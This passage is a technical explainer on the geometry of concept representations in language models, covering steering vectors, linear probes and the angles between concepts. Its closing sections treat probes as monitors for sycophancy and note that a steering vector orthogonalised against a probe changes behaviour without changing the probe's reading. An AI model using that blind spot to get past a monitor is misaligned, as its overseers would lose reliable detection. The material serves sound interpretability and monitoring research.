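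When the two concepts share a direction, the parallelogram collapses into a line, with man at 0, king at 1, woman at 4 and queen at 5. A threshold at 2.5 still separates the men from the women, but no threshold separates the commoners from the royals, so a linear probe can detect gender but not royalty. If the royalty vector were as long as the gender vector, king and woman would be at the same point, and neither a probe nor a later layer could distinguish them.

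Real concepts can have nearly parallel directions. The vectors for warmth and empathy in Qwen3-8B have a cosine of 0.94. If both had length 1 and formed the sides of a parallelogram, the representations of a warm, empathetic character and a cold, indifferent one would be 1.97 apart. Those of a warm but indifferent character and a cold but empathetic one would be only 0.35 apart, so a little noise could hide the difference.

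### When the lengths differ

A within-concept cosine of 1 for gender doesn't guarantee a parallelogram. In the trapezoid, the gender vectors are parallel, at (4, 0) for commoners and (2, 0) for royals. But the royalty vectors, (1, 2) for men and (−1, 2) for women, are 53 degrees apart. Adding woman − man to king gives (5, 2), which overshoots queen. The interaction component lies along the gender direction, so it changes only the gender vector's length, which doesn't affect the cosine.

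The usual definition of a linear representation allows such differences in length. As *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* quotes it, each pair's difference must be a positive multiple of the same vector, but the multiple can vary from pair to pair.

If *both* concepts have parallel vectors, however, equal lengths follow. Suppose queen − king is $k$ times woman − man. Then

$$\text{queen} - \text{woman} = (\text{king} - \text{man}) + (k-1)(\text{woman} - \text{man}).$$

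The left side is parallel to king − man only if $k = 1$ or the two concepts share a direction. The same argument extends to any number of concepts, taken two at a time. But measured cosines are never exactly 1, so a researcher who wants to establish a parallelogram should also compare the lengths.

### Does generalisation require a box?

A good vision model should recognise a person on top of a cat, even if its training images only show cats on top of people. Researchers call this *compositional generalisation*. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, February 2026) derives the rectangular box from it. In the proof, a fixed network computes one activation for each combination of $k$ two-valued concepts. Gradient descent with the logistic loss then trains one linear probe per concept on only some of the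 combinations.

They impose three requirements:

- **Divisibility.** The probes must leave room for every combination, so that some point in the space counts as each one.
- **Transferability.** Probes trained on any valid training set must classify all $2^k$ combinations correctly.
- **Stability.** Probes trained on different valid sets must assign the same probabilities.

The theorem covers two definitions of a valid set. One allows any set of $2^{k-1}+1$ combinations, just over half of the total. The other allows sets of $k+1$, made up of an anchor and the $k$ combinations that differ from it in one concept. Under either definition, the three requirements hold if and only if the activations follow the additive formula and the vectors of different concepts are orthogonal.

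With two concepts, both definitions allow training on any three of the four words. In the table's parallelogram, a gender probe trained on man, woman and king has its boundary at $2x - y = 4$, and one trained on man, woman and queen has its boundary at $x = 2$. Both classify the missing word correctly. But if we scale each probe so that the nearest training words score ±1, king scores −1 on the first probe and −0.5 on the second, which violates stability. In the rectangle, every choice of three words gives the boundary $x = 2$.

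The general proof uses the maximum-margin result of Soudry and colleagues. In a training set made of an anchor and its neighbours, only one example has the opposite value of a given concept, so that example must lie exactly at the margin. Every combination of concept values is that example in some valid set, and stability requires all valid sets to produce the same probe. Every combination therefore lies exactly at the margin, so changing the other concepts can't change the probe's score. Uselis and colleagues derive from this that switching a concept always adds the same vector, which is parallel to the probe's weights and orthogonal to the vectors of the other concepts.

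The orthogonality depends on stability, because a parallelogram that leans only slightly can meet the other two requirements. With king at (0.5, 2) and queen at (4.5, 2), for example, every probe trained on three of the words classifies the fourth correctly. The parallelogram in the table leans too far for that, since a royalty probe trained on man, woman and queen classifies king as a commoner. Stability is also the least realistic requirement, and Uselis and colleagues call it an idealisation. Their theorem describes what a perfectly generalising system must look like, but doesn't show that training produces one. It also assumes a fixed network with several possible sets of probes, whereas developers usually train a network once, on one dataset.

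They also prove that linear probes can read $k$ concepts in every combination only if the space has at least $k$ dimensions, regardless of how many values each concept has. For example, three two-valued concepts have eight combinations, but three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions. Superposition can represent more features than there are dimensions only because most combinations of features never occur.

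### Measurements on vision models

Uselis and colleagues then measured how close real models come to this geometry. They tested CLIP and SigLIP, which match images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. The test images had known properties such as shape, size and position. They estimated the vector for each value of a concept by averaging the activations of all the images with that value.

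Within the directions that the probes use, a sum of one vector per concept explained 40–60% of the variance in the whitened activations. Every model exceeded the random baseline, which was 12–42% depending on the dataset. The average similarity between directions was 0.53–0.55 within a concept and 0.09–0.12 between concepts. In a randomly initialised network, the similarity between concepts was 0.32, so training seems to bring the directions of different concepts closer to orthogonal.

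To test generalisation, they trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on unseen ones. Models with a better additive fit also had more accurate probes. This supports the link between geometry and generalisation, but a stronger model could have both for another reason. The fit is also far from perfect. A similarity of 0.54 corresponds to an angle of about 57 degrees between vectors that the theorem requires to be parallel. The theorem also doesn't cover models that generalise only approximately.

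### Animals and mammals

Gender and royalty can vary independently, but "mammal" and "animal" cannot, because every mammal is an animal. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derived the shape such a hierarchy should have in the last layer. "Animal" has no natural counterfactual pairs, so they started from the effect its steering vector should have, which is to make animal words more likely without changing the odds of "dog" against "sparrow". The log-odds formula then implies that all animal words have the same inner product with the animal vector. With a suitable choice of origin, all other words have an inner product of 0 with it.

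As a two-dimensional example, let the vectors for animal, mammal and bird be (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and put dog at (1, 1), sparrow at (1, −1) and oak at (0, 0). The inner products of dog, sparrow and oak with the animal vector are 1, 1 and 0, and with the mammal vector they are 2, 0 and 0. The step from animal to mammal is (0, 1), which is orthogonal to the animal vector. Park and colleagues prove that the same orthogonality holds for any category and its subcategories if the required vectors exist. The contrast between plants and animals is likewise orthogonal to the contrast between mammals and birds.

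In this example, the step from animal to mammal is orthogonal to the animal vector. The mammal and animal vectors still have a cosine of 0.71, because the mammal vector is the sum of the animal vector and that step. So a large cosine between a category and its subcategory doesn't mean that the model fails to distinguish them.

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2B with 593 noun categories from WordNet, a hierarchical database of English words. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and projected the held-out words onto it. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words, the held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the word vectors, the held-out members scored close to 0. This is good evidence that the model represents these categories linearly. Adding the vector for a contrast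 between two parent categories changed the relative odds of words from those two categories, but barely affected the relative odds of words from two subcategories.

The orthogonality itself is weaker evidence because, as an earlier section explained, whitening and high dimension make most vectors nearly orthogonal regardless of their meaning. Park and colleagues also found that the vectors for related categories form the corners of a polytope, such as a tetrahedron for mammal, bird, reptile and fish. A similar objection applies here, because any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* adds that in a high-dimensional space, a random vector almost never falls inside a polytope with fewer corners than dimensions, so finding other concepts outside the tetrahedron is not evidence that it is meaningful.

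### Hierarchy from word counts

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) accept that the hierarchy is real but explain it more simply, as a result of word co-occurrence. They use word2vec, an older method whose word vectors approximately factor a table of how often words occur near each other, relative to chance. They found that the values in this table fall roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in WordNet's hierarchy.

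If the inner product of two word vectors depends only on the number of steps between the words, then the vector for "animal" has the same inner product with the vectors for "mammal" and "bird", because "animal" is equally far from both. It is therefore orthogonal to the difference between those two vectors. This follows without any assumption about what steering should do.

Nava and Wyart prove that when concepts form a regular tree, the main directions of variation separate the branches from coarse to fine. For living things, one direction separates plants from animals, and the next separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The main directions in both word2vec and Gemma 2B matched these predictions substantially better than with shuffled labels, so high dimension alone can't explain the match.

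They also reproduced the nearly orthogonal step from a category to its subcategory using only the fitted exponential curve. Their control for this result replaces the parent category with a random one, so it has the same weakness Lee and colleagues found in Park and colleagues' control.

All these results concern words and the last layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues' method can't handle names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", an example of a baseball player. The paper extends the study of hierarchies to such names and to the middle layers.

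### Circles

Several models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. The seven steps from each day to the next form a closed loop, so they add up to zero. Averaging them to get a steering vector would therefore give a zero vector, or only noise if the points were not exact averages.

The circle probably also comes from word counts. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* notes that "Monday" occurs together with "Sunday" and "Tuesday" more often than with other days. Suppose the inner product between two days depends only on how far apart they are in the week, and falls with that distance. Apart from a component that all the days share, the two main directions of variation then give day $k$ the coordinates

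$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right),$$

up to a common scale, and these points lie on a circle. Nava and Wyart draw a general distinction from earlier work of this kind. Discrete properties such as gender produce parallelograms, and continuous ones such as the season produce circles and other smooth shapes.

A circle is still linear in a looser sense, because a single rotation by about 51 degrees moves each day of the week to the next. But steering with a rotation requires a matrix, and its effect depends on the starting point. Lee and colleagues also list spirals, which several language models use to represent numbers in addition problems, and concentric shells, which a recurrent network used to represent the position of a token.

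### Steering along a curve

If the activations lie on a curve, adding a multiple of a steering vector moves them off it. Suppose the days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. A straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre, where the model represents no day. A line from Monday to Tuesday stays at least 0.90 from the centre, so short steps keep the activations much closer to the circle.

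Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (May 2026). They asked questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer-28 activations over all the questions with the same answer. They then fitted one smooth curve, or *manifold*, through these averages and another to the model's output probabilities. The probabilities also form a loop, because the model gives most of the remaining probability to neighbouring days.

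Distances along the two curves were almost proportional. The table shows how strongly distances along the output curve correlate with two measures of distance between activations.

| Task | Along the activation curve | In a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Letters and ages lie on open curves instead of loops, so the problem isn't limited to cyclical concepts.

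Wurgaft and colleagues then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along a path from one answer to another. Along the curve, the probability moved smoothly through the answers in between, for example from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along a straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day.

This result follows partly from the method, since the curve passes through or near the average activation for "Tuesday" and it's unsurprising that the model answers "Tuesday" there. The reverse experiment is more informative. Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that would make the output probabilities follow their natural loop, and the resulting path bent the same way as the curve fitted to the activations. However, they had to know the possible answers and their order in advance, which is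 easy for days but harder for a concept like honesty.

Both paths start and end at the same points. A straight steering vector can therefore work for a two-valued concept, where only the endpoint matters, even if the activations in between would be unnatural.

### A cylinder around each input

Steering can also be unreliable when every concept has a fixed direction. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) begin with a single text and a target concept. Let $v_d$ be the vector from the text's representation to that of a fluent text that expresses the concept. They assume that $v_d$ is a sum of many concept vectors, which may overlap. Each concept vector has a part along $v_d$ and a part orthogonal to it, and the orthogonal parts must sum to zero.

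A steering vector averaged over many texts usually deviates from $v_d$. According to Gao and colleagues, the effect of this deviation depends on its direction within a plane orthogonal to $v_d$. One axis of the plane is the orthogonal part of the target concept, and the other is the main direction in which the orthogonal parts of the other concepts vary. The deviation helps steering if the target concept dominates it, but delays or suppresses the steering effect if the other concepts do. The line along $v_d$ and the plane around it give the hypothesis its name.

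Suppose $v_d$ points along (1, 0, 0) and the target concept's orthogonal part points along (0, 1, 0). The steering vectors (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0) both have a cosine of 0.8 with $v_d$, but the first should work better. Gao and colleagues argue that one can estimate the size of the deviation for a given text, but can't tell from $v_d$ which directions are favourable, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same $v_d$. They report that experiments on 100 concepts in several models support this structure.

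The cylinder is partly a choice of coordinates, since we can split any vector into a part along a chosen axis and a part orthogonal to it. The further claim that some directions around the axis help and others hinder needs evidence. Gao and colleagues also argue that concepts must overlap because a model has too few dimensions for them all. This argument is weak for large models, where even a million vectors can be nearly orthogonal. Overlap between related concepts, such as warmth and empathy, is a better reason to expect the effect.

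The hypothesis challenges the idea of linear representations less than the circles do because, under it, each concept's direction stays fixed. Only the other changes needed to produce fluent writing vary between texts.

### Cosines between averages

Most of the between-concept cosines in earlier sections compare average vectors. Suppose that concept A has a different steering vector $a_i$ in each context, that B has the vectors $b_j$, and that all of them have length 1. Let $c_A$ be the average cosine between two of A's vectors, $c_B$ the same for B, and $c_{AB}$ the average cosine between a vector of A and a vector of B. With many contexts, the cosine between the two average vectors is approximately

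$$\cos(\bar a, \bar b) \approx \frac{c_{AB}}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}}.$$

If $c_A$ and $c_B$ are 0.05 and $c_{AB}$ is 0.02, the averages have a cosine of 0.4, even though the two concepts' individual vectors are nearly orthogonal on average. Averaging removes the variation between contexts and leaves the small part they share. Averaging is useful if that variation is noise, but here the variation is a real property of the model.

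The inner product of the average vector $\bar a$ with a direction is exactly the average distance that switching concept A moves the activation along that direction, for the contexts in the sample, but it doesn't give the effect in any one context. In the trapezoid, the cosine between the average gender and royalty vectors is 0, as in the rectangle, but becoming royal moves a man 1 unit in the female direction and a woman 1 unit in the male direction. If the sample had twice as many men as women, these shifts would no longer cancel and the cosine would not be 0.

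A simple check is to divide the length of a concept's average vector by the typical length of its individual vectors. The ratio is 1 if the vectors are identical and 0 for the steps around a circle. With $c_A = 0.05$, it is about 0.22, so the average vector accounts for only about 5% of a typical individual vector's squared length.

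## What do the angles between concepts imply for steering and probing?

Adding one concept's vector to an activation also changes the score of every other concept that isn't orthogonal to it. Let $a$ and $b$ be vectors of length 1 for concepts A and B, at an angle $\theta$, and let an activation's score on B be its inner product with $b$. Adding $s$ units of $a$ to the activation $h$ changes that score by

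$$(h + s\,a)\cdot b - h\cdot b = s\cos\theta.$$

With $s = 5$ and a cosine of 0.3, B's score rises by 1.5. In Qwen3-8B, the warmth and empathy vectors have a cosine of 0.943, so steering five units along the warmth vector would raise the empathy score by 4.7.

The obvious remedy is to subtract B's part from the steering vector, which leaves

$$a' = a - (\cos\theta)\,b.$$

This vector is orthogonal to $b$, but its length is only $\sin\theta$. To move A's score as far as the original vector did, the experimenter has to scale it to $1/\sin\theta$ times the original's length.

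| Cosine | Change in B's score from 5 units of $a$ | Length of $a$ left after removing B | Length needed to move A's score by 5 and B's by 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 5 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 95% | 5.2 |
| 0.682 | 3.4 | 73% | 6.8 |
| 0.943 | 4.7 | 33% | 15 |

Projecting one concept vector out of another shortens the second by only about 5% when their cosine is 0.3. At a cosine of 0.943, it leaves a third of the vector's length but most of the estimation error, so the error becomes about three times as large relative to the signal.

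The calculation uses the same vector $b$ to represent B and to measure it. If B's probe differs from its steering vector, the side effect depends on the angle between that probe and A's steering vector. In the earlier example with "cat" at (1, 0) and "happy" at (1, 1), the steering vectors have a cosine of 0.71, but the cat probe is (1, −1), so adding the happy vector doesn't change the cat probe's reading. Orthogonalising the happy vector against the cat vector, which is meant to prevent side effects, gives (0, 1), and adding that vector lowers the cat probe's reading by 1.

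### A score is not a behaviour

A change of 1.5 in a linear score may have no visible effect. Later layers may not use the score's direction. Even in the last layer, where the score can be the log-odds between two answers, raising it from −6 to −4.5 only raises the probability from 0.2% to 1.1%. The same change from −0.75 would raise the probability from 32% to 68%.

Larger changes can also have effects that reverse. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified language model that has a free embedding for each context and predicts its training data perfectly. They steer it with a difference of means. For each token $z$, let $M(z)$ be its average log-probability in contexts that express the concept minus its average in contexts that don't. Steering with strength $\alpha$ then gives

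$$P_\alpha(z) \propto P_0(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}.$$

A token's probability rises only while $M(z)$ is greater than the average of $M$ over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average increases with $\alpha$, so the probabilities of most tokens rise, peak and then fall.

Suppose a model continues "The weather today is" with "fine" (90%), "lovely" (9%) or "glorious" (1%), and a cheerfulness vector has $M$ equal to 0, 1 and 2 for these words. The probability of "lovely" peaks at 32% when $\alpha$ is 2.25. By $\alpha = 5$ it has fallen to 6% and "glorious" has risen to 94%, although the log-odds of "lovely" over "fine" increase steadily with $\alpha$.

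Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as steering strength increases, the probabilities of tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than those of tokens within it, and found the predicted patterns in eleven language models. The total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve, so a small push can have little effect. Their theory assumes that each token belongs to exactly one concept and each context expresses only one, so it doesn't cover interference between overlapping concepts.

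### The cost of orthogonalising

In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) give the clearest report of the practical drawbacks of orthogonalising vectors. They computed vectors for the "Big Five" personality traits from texts that score high or low on each trait.

| | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.33 | 0.25 | −0.55 | 0.37 |
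| Conscientiousness | | 0.04 | −0.41 | 0.33 |
| Extraversion | | | −0.46 | 0.68 |
| Neuroticism | | | | −0.48 |

Making all five vectors orthogonal reduced the dependencies but caused a "substantial drop in steering efficacy", though Bhandari and colleagues don't give a figure. They argue that traits rely on shared meaning that the model needs to write coherently, and that removing it pushes the activations outside their natural range. They settled on orthogonalising only pairs with a cosine above 0.5, which in this table are just extraversion and openness.

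Simple geometry could account for part of the drop. Based on the cosines in the table, the openness vector would keep about 65% of its length after losing everything it shares with the other four. At the same multiplier, it would move the openness score only 43% as far. Also, three directions account for 93–96% of the variance among the five trait vectors in the four models analysed. Five vectors can't be mutually orthogonal in three dimensions, so strict orthogonalisation has to use directions in which the traits barely differ, which are the most likely to be noise.

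The study steered one trait at a time and reported scores only for that trait. It therefore shows that orthogonalising has a drawback, but not how much interference it prevents.

### Several concepts at once

*ORBIT* (2026) points out that the vectors for different attributes can have very different lengths, so the longest ones dominate when several are simply added to steer multiple concepts together. Suppose one vector has length 10, another has length 1, and their cosine is −0.3. Adding both changes the second concept's score by $1 - 3 = -2$, so the model moves away from the second concept even though the experimenter added its vector.

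Scaling the vectors to equal length prevents this, but overlap still distorts the result. Adding five units each of warmth and empathy would raise both scores by 9.7, so raising each score by 5 would take only about 2.6 units of each. An average over concepts can hide such failures, so *ORBIT* proposes a measure of success that is positive only when every targeted attribute improves.

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) limits the range of steering strengths and orthogonalises the vectors before adding them, but reports that some interference remains. The activations for coordination and power separated clearly, whereas those for warmth and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not. The paper suggests that some examples meant to express only warmth or only sycophancy may have expressed both. If so, the two vectors overlap partly because of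 these examples, and better ones would help more than orthogonalising.

Overlap between two concept directions matters more when steering should suppress one behaviour but preserve the other. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes giving in without good reason from changing an answer in response to good evidence. A vector that suppresses the first behaviour may also suppress the second. The paper tries orthogonalising the two directions on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, but presents this as a preliminary exploration rather than a full remedy.

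### Predicting whether a vector will steer

The angle between two concepts affects what else a steering vector changes, but whether the vector works at all seems to depend more on the angles within its own concept.

Braun computed a steering vector for each of his 36 behaviour datasets, using 250 pairs of answers at layer 13 of LLaMA-2 7B Chat, and tested it on 500 other prompts. He measured agreement within a dataset as the average cosine between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer prompts on which steering backfired. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer were far apart along the vector relative to their spread.

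Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety, and to six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama families. Their measure of steerability is how steeply the log-odds of the desired answer rise with the steering multiplier. They compared it with four properties of the activations, including a signal-to-noise ratio,

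$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma^+ + \operatorname{Tr}\Sigma^-},$$

where $\mu$ is the steering vector and the denominator is the total variance within the two groups. "Manifold capacity" measures how few random dimensions are enough to separate the groups, and "intrinsic dimension" estimates how many dimensions the individual differences occupy.

| Property | Correlation with steerability, by model | Correlation after controlling for dataset |
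|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69–0.82 | 0.74 |
| Agreement with the steering vector | 0.63–0.82 | 0.65 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47–0.76 | 0.47 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16–0.39 | 0.33 |

Some of this correlation may arise because the measures are all related to the length of the steering vector. The slope is steeper for a longer vector because the same multiplier then makes a larger change to the activations. The signal-to-noise ratio also grows with length, and differences that agree more have a longer average. Repeating the test with all vectors scaled to the same length would show how much of the correlation depends on direction.

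Bhattarai and Alhanai also tested what these measures detect on artificial activations built from known feature vectors. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched the true feature, but −0.01 with the largest overlap between features. Overlap can still matter in real data, where a second concept often differs systematically between the two groups. The resulting vector can then have a high signal-to-noise ratio while pointing partly towards the wrong concept. Their construction excludes this problem because the other features are random noise and don't differ systematically between the groups.

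### The cost of finding a good vector

A weak result can also mean that the experimenter chose the wrong layer or strength. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a useful single vector often exists but takes a lot of searching to find. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B towards 20 concepts, such as apathy or a tendency to describe everything in terms of cooking. For each concept, an automatic search tried 50 combinations of layer and strength, and another model judged the outputs.

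Before the search, they computed 500 differences per concept by applying five pairs of contrasting prompts to each of 100 questions. They then ranked the layers by the average cosine between these differences at the last token of the prompt. When they searched only the top 15 layers, reaching 95% of the best result took 8.2 trials on average instead of 13.7, and the best result barely changed. But the restriction noticeably hurt steering in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points on a 100-point scale.

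To explain why some concepts remained difficult, Robertson and colleagues looked for the source of the disagreement. They defined *granularity* as the average cosine between differences for the same question, divided by the average cosine over all pairs of differences. If the first average is 0.6 and the second is 0.2, granularity is 3. In that case, the prompts mostly agree about the concept's direction for any given question, but the direction changes from one question to the next. Better prompts can't correct this, because the variation lies in how the model represents the concept.

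For concepts with higher granularity, the best results were worse (a correlation of −0.46) and more trials were needed (a correlation of about 0.4). Both correlations are moderate, and granularity leaves almost 80% of the variance in the best results unexplained. None of these studies shows that agreement *causes* steerability, as Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge about their own. The evidence still makes agreement a useful check, because it can be measured with little compute before any steering.

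### Angle and length

Adding a steering vector to an activation changes both its direction and its length. The longer the activation, the less its direction changes. If a steering vector of length 5 is at a right angle to an activation of length 10, their sum has a cosine of 0.45 with the steering vector. If the activation has length 50, the cosine is only 0.10.

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated the effects of an activation's direction and length in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes trained on activations scaled to length 1 were almost as accurate as probes trained on the original activations, while probes given only the length were close to chance. For these concepts, nearly all the information a linear probe can use is in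 the direction.

Length still affected the quality of the text. In one experiment, they replaced each activation of length $r$ with

$$\beta r\left(\gamma\, a + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\;v\right),$$

where $a$ is the steering vector and $v$ is the direction of the part of the activation orthogonal to it, both of length 1. The cosine with the steering vector is then exactly $\gamma$, and $\beta$ changes only the length. At $\gamma = 0.7$, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 1.2 reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. The measures of the steered behaviour stayed within about 2.5 percentage points.

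Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strongly steered activation of fixed length has too little capacity left for everything else. If the activation starts orthogonal to $a$, rotating it to a cosine of $\gamma = 0.7$ without changing its length leaves the part orthogonal to $a$ at 71% of its original length. This lowers the scores of other concepts, even those orthogonal to the steered one. With $\beta = 1.2$, that part keeps 86% of its length. Ordinary addition keeps all of it, but makes the activation 1.4 times as long to reach the same cosine.

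However, this explanation is incomplete, because transformers of this kind rescale each activation to a standard size before it enters an attention or feed-forward block. The next block therefore receives the same proportions whatever $\beta$ is. Later updates change the direction of a longer activation less, which could also affect the text, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

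### Using a probe in a new context

A probe's accuracy in a new context depends on the within-concept cosine $\alpha$. Yang and colleagues derive the relationship using coloured shapes. The probe is the shape vector measured on red images, scaled to length 1, and the test is whether it can tell blue squares from blue circles. Let $u$ be the shape vector for blue images and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of their scores along the probe. The average blue square then lies $\alpha\|u\|/2$ above the midpoint between blue squares and blue circles, and the average blue circle lies equally far below it. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the error rate is approximately

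$$P_{\text{error}} \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{\alpha\,\|u\|}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

| Cosine $\alpha$ | Error when $\|u\|/\sigma = 4$ | Error when $\|u\|/\sigma = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 0.67 | 9% | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 27% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −0.8 | 95% | 99.9% |

A moderate cosine is harmless if the two classes are far enough apart. If the cosine is negative, greater separation between the classes makes the probe wrong more often. The formula closely matched the error of probes on a deep ReLU network that Yang and colleagues trained on synthetic data.

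It also assumes that the researcher recentres the scores on the midpoint for blue images. A deployed probe usually keeps its old threshold, so the angle between *different* concepts, here colour and shape, matters too. Suppose the two shape vectors are parallel and $\|u\|/\sigma = 4$, but changing the colour from red to blue lowers every score along the shape probe by $\sigma$. The probe's direction is still right, but it now misclassifies 16% of blue squares and 0.1% of blue circles, which raises the overall error from 2.3% to 8%.

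### False alarms

A probe for one concept can also respond to another concept whose vector is partly aligned with the first. Suppose a difference-of-means probe flags sycophancy, the sycophancy vector is four standard deviations long, and the threshold is halfway along it. The probe then flags 2.3% of ordinary answers. If the warmth vector is equally long and has a cosine of 0.3 with the sycophancy vector, warm but honest answers score 1.2 standard deviations higher than ordinary ones, and the probe flags 21% of them. At a cosine of 0.943, it would flag 96%.

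The effect on a monitor's usefulness depends on how common the other concept is. If 1% of answers are sycophantic and another 10% are warm but honest, the cosine of 0.3 reduces the share of correct alarms from 30% to 19%. A negative cosine causes missed detections instead of false alarms. If curtness had a cosine of −0.3 with sycophancy, the probe would miss 21% of sycophantic answers that are also curt, compared with 2.3% of the others.

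Overall accuracy can hide this problem, because if only the sycophantic answers in a test set are warm, a probe that detects warmth will score well. The most direct control is to test all four combinations of sycophancy and warmth and measure the error rate for each. Another is to compare each positive example with a copy that differs only in the monitored concept, as in the study of harmful prompts in OLMo-3.

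If warm answers appear equally often in both groups of the training data, a probe of the form $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)$ can discount warmth, much as it discounted gender in the earlier example of French and English texts. With a cosine of 0.3 between the two concepts and the same noise in every direction, false alarms on warm, honest answers fall from 21% to about 3.5%. With a cosine of 0.943, they fall only from 96% to 30%, and the probe also misses 30% of the sycophantic answers that aren't warm.

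When a sycophancy probe responds to warmth, comparing it with unrelated probes can help find the cause. If a probe for verb tense also responds to warmth, the sycophancy probe's response probably comes from something the activations or the prompt templates have in common, not from a link between warmth and sycophancy.

A probe can't check a steering vector that was orthogonalised against it. Adding the vector leaves the probe's reading at that layer unchanged by construction, even if the model becomes more sycophantic, so the check has to use the model's answers.
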